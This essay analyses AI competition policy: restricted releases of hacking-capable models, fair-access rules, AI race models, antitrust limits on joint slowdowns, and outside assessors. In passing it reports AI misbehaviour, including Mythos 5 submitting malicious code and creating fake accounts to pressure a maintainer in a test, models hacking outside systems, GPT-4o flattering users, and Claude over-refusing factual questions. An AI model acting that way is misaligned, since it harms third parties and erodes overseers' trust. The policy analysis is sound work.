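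GPT-5.6 was released under stricter limits than GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI considered Astra more dangerous. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines "Critical" as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI nevertheless planned to offer Astra to paying customers within days of its launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). One explanation is that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards over the summer. It had also delayed Astra for further testing, and later that month it withdrew another planned release, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026).

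The government may also have applied different rules by then, but the public cannot check. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the June order an involuntary approval system, and an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reached much the same view. US exchanges, by contrast, must file rule changes with the SEC.

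### Kingmakers and shut-out rivals

Security companies left out of a restricted release have reason to complain even if the developer's reasons for restricting it are sincere. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. A security company with early access can learn what the model does well and build products around it while its rivals wait. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview on 7 April. A competitor outside the project could not apply for a Mythos model through Anthropic's general programme until 6 October, almost six months later. The number of sales this moved between security companies is unknown.

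Applying the selection criteria evenly would not have removed the advantage. A young security company with 500 customers would fail a test based on harm to 100 million people, however good its product was. The same problem arose with exchanges' fast connections, which were open to everyone on equal terms but useful mainly to the largest trading firms.

A developer may also sell products that compete with its customers' products. On 21 August Anthropic started running Claude Security, its service for scanning code and suggesting repairs, on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because users receive only findings and suggested patches and cannot steer the model towards an attack. A rival's scanner could work in the same way. Anthropic was helping selected partners build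 such products, but in early October an earlier version of *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants, said that applications for products were not yet open to other companies. Anthropic later began accepting defensive products whose users can't direct the model.

That order of events may have a good safety reason, since a developer can inspect its own product more easily than someone else's, but outsiders cannot tell whether the motive is safety or commercial.

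The best-documented cases of companies losing access come from 2025, when Anthropic openly gave commercial reasons. In June it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf was a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. It complained that it had received less than five days' notice and had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to use it for lasting customers. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

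In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing services. OpenAI answered that testing rivals' models is normal in the industry and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for comparisons and safety tests.

A month later, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from China and other unsupported regions. It said such companies might have to help their governments and might use Claude to train competing models. The first reason concerns security, and the second is at least partly commercial.

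Unlike exchanges, AI developers have no duty to serve competitors, so they seldom need to cite safety to refuse a rival. Citing safety would become useful if a law required them to serve competitors but let them refuse dangerous ones.

### Why refusing can make people safer

A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. By early June, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If programmers could repair 50 a day, clearing 10,000 would take 200 days, and releasing the unrestricted model after 60 days would leave 7,000 for attackers to look for. This is a reason to delay release, but it weakens as programmers repair the flaws.

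The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that their ability to break into computer networks grew quickly in 2026. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model that the government had confined to 20 companies in June, never did.

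Nobody was defending that network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a real attack would probably be harder. The institute had also switched off the safeguards. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but good evidence of what someone could do with the unrestricted version that an access rule would help people get.

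Vetting customers does not prevent every problem. In a July test by the institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. The testers were the sort of careful, authorised users that an access programme is meant to admit, so a programme also needs rules about how approved customers run the model.

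### One applicant under the current rules

A hypothetical company with eight staff has existed for 18 months. Its clients pay it to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. It wants to use Anthropic's model to write working attacks, which the public version blocks.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks, and Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids. The company needs Red Team Access. Since it has none of the recognised accreditations, it must show that it registered at least a year ago, has public information about its services, employs at least two testers with offensive security qualifications, and has recently worked for a client. It must also confirm a list of security measures,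 including background checks on staff and phishing-resistant logins.

Decisions are meant to take two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. If the company qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while it waits. To use the model on clients' systems, it needs a second approval, which takes about another week. Its own staff have to run the model and check the results before a client sees them.

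If the company passes all these tests but earns 60 percent of its income from police forces, Anthropic still refuses it under the October version of the guide, which takes a more cautious approach to organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The company can apply again after seven days, and the guide describes no other form of appeal. Anthropic may also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

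OpenAI's criteria leave more room for judgement. Besides identity, risk and intended use, OpenAI weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which will be easier for a large security vendor to show than for a team of eight.

### The same applicant under a fair-access rule

A rule modelled on finance would require published criteria, even application, specific reasons for a refusal and an appeal to somebody independent.

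Anthropic has already published most of its criteria. A fair-access rule would add some precision, for example by defining "primarily" as more than half of income. That would help a company decide whether to apply, but it would also help a contractor for a hostile intelligence service arrange its accounts to show 49 percent.

The rule would help competition most by requiring developers to apply their standards evenly. A developer would have to record its decisions, as large private trading platforms do under Regulation ATS, and an inspector could compare them. If Anthropic had admitted a larger firm with the same share of police work as one it refused, it would have to explain the difference. The inspector could also ask why Claude Security ran on Mythos 5 before outside companies could apply to offer similar scanners. Developers would find it harder to present a commercial refusal as a safety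 decision.

Explaining refusals and allowing appeals is more difficult, because specific reasons help malicious applicants as well as honest ones. Suppose 10,000 people and companies apply, 100 of them malicious, and the developer's checks stop 90 of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuse 10 percent of the honest ones. Everyone refused applies once more. If the developer gives no reasons, 50 percent of the refused honest applicants and 10 percent of the refused malicious ones succeed. If it gives specific reasons, honest applicants learn which document was missing and 80 percent succeed, but malicious applicants also learn what gave them away and 30 percent succeed.

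| | Honest applicants admitted | Malicious applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| After the first decision | 8,910 | 10 |
| After a second try without reasons | 9,405 | 19 |
| After a second try with reasons | 9,702 | 37 |

Explaining refusals admits 297 more honest applicants and 18 more malicious ones. The percentages are invented, but any rule that requires explanations will have this effect to some degree. An exchange can tolerate this because a dishonest broker mostly costs other people money and leaves a record of trades. One person with an unrestricted hacking model might do far more damage than the 16 or so additional defenders admitted for each malicious applicant could prevent, or might do very little because the developer is monitoring them. Nobody has good figures for either outcome.

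The rule could limit the leak by treating two kinds of refusal differently. Telling an applicant that it lacks a certificate or that its registration doesn't match reveals little. If the developer suspects misuse, it could give the applicant a general reason and send the whole file to an independent reviewer. No such reviewer exists yet, though Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over large security projects such as Glasswing. Even with a reviewer, Specialized Access decisions would be hard to review, because Anthropic makes them with the US government and some of the evidence may be secret.

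Appeals also take time and staff. If half of the 990 honest applicants who were initially refused appealed, and each case took ten hours, the reviews would take one person about three years. A 90-day appeal would be of limited use to the made-up company, because Anthropic's programme opened in October with Mythos 5.1 and had moved on to Mythos 5.2 by the end of November. Letting applicants use the model during an appeal would spare honest ones this delay, but it would also give malicious ones three months of access. Anthropic grants the lower level in the meantime, which is a sensible compromise.

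A developer that finds a duty to serve all qualified customers too burdensome could still withhold the unrestricted version of its model from everyone and use it only in its own research. That would leave defenders worse off than they are under the present system. Competition gives some protection, since a company that Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI.

### How long a refusal lasts

Restricted releases can limit access to these capabilities only until open-weight models match them, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards without anyone's approval. The UK institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking ability. On that estimate, counting from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November 2026. An equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and April 2027. In June,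 Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards.

Followers may take longer to match models that outsiders never get to use, because they can't distil them. Selling only patches and alerts, as Claude Security does, also gives followers little to copy.

The US framework does not cover open-weight models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A voluntary arrangement with American developers does not bind a company in Beijing. Export controls work on chips, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

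An access rule for restricted models would matter mainly in the first few months after each release. If open-weight models are six months behind and an appeal takes three months, a security company that wins its appeal has about three months to use the model before attackers can download a comparable one.

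## Whether more competitors make AI development safer

Interoperability and fair-access rules would help more developers compete at the frontier. Competition usually benefits customers, but developers may compete by spending less time on safety. In most models of an AI race, adding a competitor raises the risk of disaster.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success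 at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams.

A large µ means capability matters more than skipping precautions. If µ is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, and e is 1, meaning each team thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Neither knows how capable either team is, and both start with s at 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Since winning has an expected value of 0.8, the team gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because the cut makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Each team therefore benefits from cutting its safety, and both stop at s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

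The race then ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would have been 0.5 if both had maintained complete safety.

When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the risk is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. In the example, adding a third team therefore raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, while halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with e set to 1.

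| µ | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| 6 | 3 | 0% | 3% | 22% |

If all capabilities are public, adding a team always raises the risk, because the leader can maintain a safety level of only its lead over the second team divided by e, and leads shrink as teams are added. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding a team raises the risk unless µ is at least e times the new number of teams, in which case the risk stays at zero.

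If each team knows only its own capability, adding a team can lower the risk, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With e at 1, a third team raises the risk when µ is below 81/16 (about 5.1) and lowers it when µ is higher. At that threshold the risk is already only about 5 percent. With e at 0.5, the threshold is about 2.7, where the risk is about 11 percent.

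Teams are always safest when they don't know any team's capabilities, including their own. When e is 1, learning rivals' capabilities as well as one's own raises the risk if µ is above 1 and makes no difference if µ is lower. For two teams with e at 0.5, knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own until µ reaches about 1.7. Public rankings of AI models may therefore add a risk that customers don't see, because they show developers how close the race is.

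The model has a single race with one winner, and it leaves out customers and small accidents that teams could learn from. It is more useful for explaining why caution can collapse than for predicting how often it will.

### What later models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed and raises existential risk. Above a critical number of companies, each keeps racing even though the expected value to it of reaching AGI is negative. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of companies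 is above or below the critical number. Consolidation helps in some of the cases studied, and so does a cautious public competitor.

The effect of more competitors on safety depends partly on who would suffer from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on developers that ignore safety, which gives them more reason to be careful than a shared catastrophe would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the other extreme, in which rivals race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

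*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model AI development in which a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize.

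| Scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, one slowing alone | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

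Each of N developers counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds, but keeps all of the commercial advantage. With three developers, each accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. A common rule that maximised the developers' joint value would require a reduction of only 0.0025, because one of them wins the prize however fast they go.

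The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the table is not evidence that racing is that dangerous. If he assumes 25 percent, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4 percent. He also assumes that a new developer brings its own chips and that total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. When he instead assumes that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises from one developer to five in every case he calculates.

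In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Pooling findings would remove the reason to race, much as pooling orders removes the reason to prefer the largest exchange. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and the model does not account for what foreign rivals or criminals might do with the findings.

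### What competition has done to safety commitments

Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to unilateral pauses. It argued that if one developer stopped while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

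Gan's results support only part of that argument. When one developer holds back alone, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The other two developers slow down too, apparently because each now has only one serious rival, though they would tend to speed up if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of their business. But Gan assumes that all the developers are equally careful. If the most careful one pauses, its customers and influence pass to less careful developers, which is the outcome Anthropic feared.

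OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025. Its revised safety framework allowed it to relax requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may simply have shown bad judgement, since a company without rivals can ignore warnings too.

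*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested competitive pressure on people playing a simplified game and found that falling behind led to unsafe choices. The players risked very little, but the finding matters for fast followers, which are behind by definition.

Competition has sometimes helped safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But companies can weaken these policies when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic and OpenAI later did.

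Customers sometimes also reward restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. But users also made OpenAI restore GPT-4o when it tried to retire the model. Customers seem to punish faults they can see, and they can't see a model's ability to help build a weapon.

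### Why several developers may be safer

A company that alone controlled the strongest AI would have enormous power over its customers, and eventually perhaps over its government. Anyone it refused access could not get an equally strong model elsewhere. A government could also take over or misuse one developer more easily than several. The race models leave this danger out because they include only accidents.

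Having several developers also provides a backup. When the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models in June 2026, its customers could still use OpenAI's and Google's. Different models may also fail in different ways, so a flaw that lets attackers control one need not affect every company that uses AI. This protection is weaker if developers train their models on similar data or on each other's outputs.

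Competition also makes it possible to judge how well a developer is doing by comparing it with its rivals. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them but made more mistakes. If there were only one developer, nobody could tell whether either result was avoidable. A regulator could use the best developer's safeguards as evidence of what the others could do.

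### Why fewer developers may be safer

The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse. If each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe enough to release, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 14 percent with three developers and 34 percent with eight. Developers use similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated and the true increase is smaller.

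If there were fewer developers, they would find it easier to agree on a pause and to check that everyone was keeping to it. Thieves would have fewer places to steal a model from. A leader with no close rival could use its lead to work on safety, although it might not choose to.

The research group Forethought examined the extreme case, a single Western project, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Such a project would end racing among Western developers, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. The United States might use a larger lead to slow down or might push harder, and China might respond with a bigger effort. Government help could improve security, but the government could also help several companies, and a single project would be a more tempting target. Forethought tentatively concluded that a single project would probably be worse than several, mainly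 because it would concentrate power, and recommended improving whichever arrangement emerges.

The strongest reply is that the project could have built-in checks, such as congressional oversight, several governments as partners, and a duty to share access. But a government that centralised AI in a hurry would probably add these checks later, if at all, and by then the project might be too powerful to accept them. It would also be hard to break up once it had absorbed its rivals' staff, chips and models, whereas separate developers can still merge later.

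Consolidation might also reduce the number of competitors only temporarily. Open-weight developers have been just months behind the frontier, so merging the leading American developers would remove the closest rivals but leave these followers. The merger would stop the race only if the followers depend heavily on the leaders' published models and methods.

### One developer's pause and a halt for everyone

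During the flash crash of May 2010, orders bypassed the one exchange that had slowed trading. US regulators then adopted trading halts that apply to every venue. Similarly, if one AI developer stops selling a model, its customers can switch to a rival, and a model router may move them within seconds. If the developer stops training and gives up rented chips, rivals can rent those chips.

A common halt for AI would need a trigger, such as a model passing an agreed test of its ability to hack or automate AI research. All developers would then stop releasing models above that level, or stop training runs above a set size, until they had met a safety standard. Because they would all stop together, no developer would lose customers or staff to a domestic rival.

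A halt on releases is fairly similar to a trading halt. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed that a developer can withdraw a model from every customer within hours, and the company restored the models in under three weeks. But copies of open-weight models would keep running during a halt.

Halting AI training is much harder than halting trading. Share prices are public and change by the second, so every exchange knows when a limit has been reached. A developer's progress is mostly secret, and a training run takes weeks or months. To know when to call a halt, regulators would need reports from inside each company or records of who is using large blocks of chips. Exchanges were also able to cancel more than 20,000 trades on the evening of the flash crash, but a discovery can't be undone once researchers know about it.

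A five-minute trading halt also gives buyers time to return, while an AI pause would have to last long enough for safety research to make progress. Developers could keep buying chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that four times the computing makes research twice as fast. On those assumptions, research would restart at double speed after a 12-month pause, and work that would have taken 18 months without the pause would take about 11. The pause would delay the finish by only about five months, though safety research could still use that extra time. A longer delay would require limits on computing too.

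A US rule would not bind foreign developers. After a year-long American halt, a Chinese developer that started four months behind could be eight months ahead if it kept up its pace. It might slow down, since it would have no new American models to copy and US export controls would still limit its chips. This risk is a good reason to keep a purely American halt short or to negotiate with China first, but it isn't a reason for American developers to race each other.

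### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but argue that an agreement to do so deprives customers of better products.

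US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing as automatically illegal and weigh the harms and benefits of many other agreements. A shared method for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon should be fairly easy to defend, because it doesn't restrict anyone's sales. An agreement to delay better models is closer to an agreement to restrict output, which competitors normally may not make, even for good reasons.

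Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for an antitrust waiver. Developers later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a joint slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion that developers wanted to shield themselves from competition is reasonable because, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it.

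Lawyers disagree about how much developers need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Gan notes that the Department of Justice already has guidance for weighing the benefits and harms of research joint ventures and standard-setting. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors about a coordinated slowdown and presented both the view that current law is enough and the view that developers need special protection.

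Stock exchanges largely avoid this problem because the SEC approves the rules under which they halt trading together. They might face a lawsuit if they privately agreed to close for an afternoon. A government order or an approved plan would give AI developers much firmer legal protection than supportive posts to one another, and would let officials reject terms that mainly protect incumbents.

### A FINRA for AI

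FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that supervises US brokers and answers to the SEC. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modeled on it. AI developers would pay for the body, which would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The Trump administration was considering a similar regulator that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

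Such a body could pay salaries that attract engineers, which government agencies struggle to do. It could also monitor activity across developers, as FINRA does across exchanges, and might catch a user who splits a cyberattack between two AI models.

The weakness of a self-regulatory body for AI is its small number of members. FINRA supervises thousands of firms and doesn't depend heavily on any one broker's fees. If five AI developers shared the cost equally, each would supply a fifth of the budget. The body would also depend on their staff for much of its expertise, and members could write standards that suit large companies and burden newcomers. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, concludes from finance that such organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained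 why an AI agency cannot work*, worries more about political control and prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator run from the White House.

Private regulation of AI developers also raises a constitutional problem, which Kevin Frazier examines in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't hold that power alone. A private AI body that could halt a developer's training would need a government agency to oversee it, and AI has no equivalent of the SEC.

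The administration instead obtained a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu reports, and Amodei called it only "a start".

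Audits alone might achieve less than expected if developers respond to lower danger by racing faster, as they do in Gan's model. When every developer in the model raises the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. That reduction would still be well worth having, but with a common speed limit as well, risk would fall to 4 percent.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

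Two developers went further than the accord that autumn. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. About a month later OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations also publish independently, though OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

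The timing fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, since OpenAI followed a rival's example within weeks. But OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after firing three safety researchers on 9 October for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. They dispute this, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns. If employees now hesitate to speak to assessors, the assessors will learn less from their access to the building and its computers.

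METR's presence at both companies makes it the closest thing AI has to FINRA, which monitors trading across exchanges. METR could notice that one company had solved a problem the other still had, although confidentiality may prevent it from saying so. It could also help with the hardest part of a common halt, which is knowing when a secret model has reached the point that triggers the halt.

Bank examiners, however, work for a government that can fine a bank, restrict its business or close it. The AI assessors work by invitation, within limits the companies have accepted, and can't stop a training run. They can publish a warning, but the developer decides whether to act on it while its rivals continue training.
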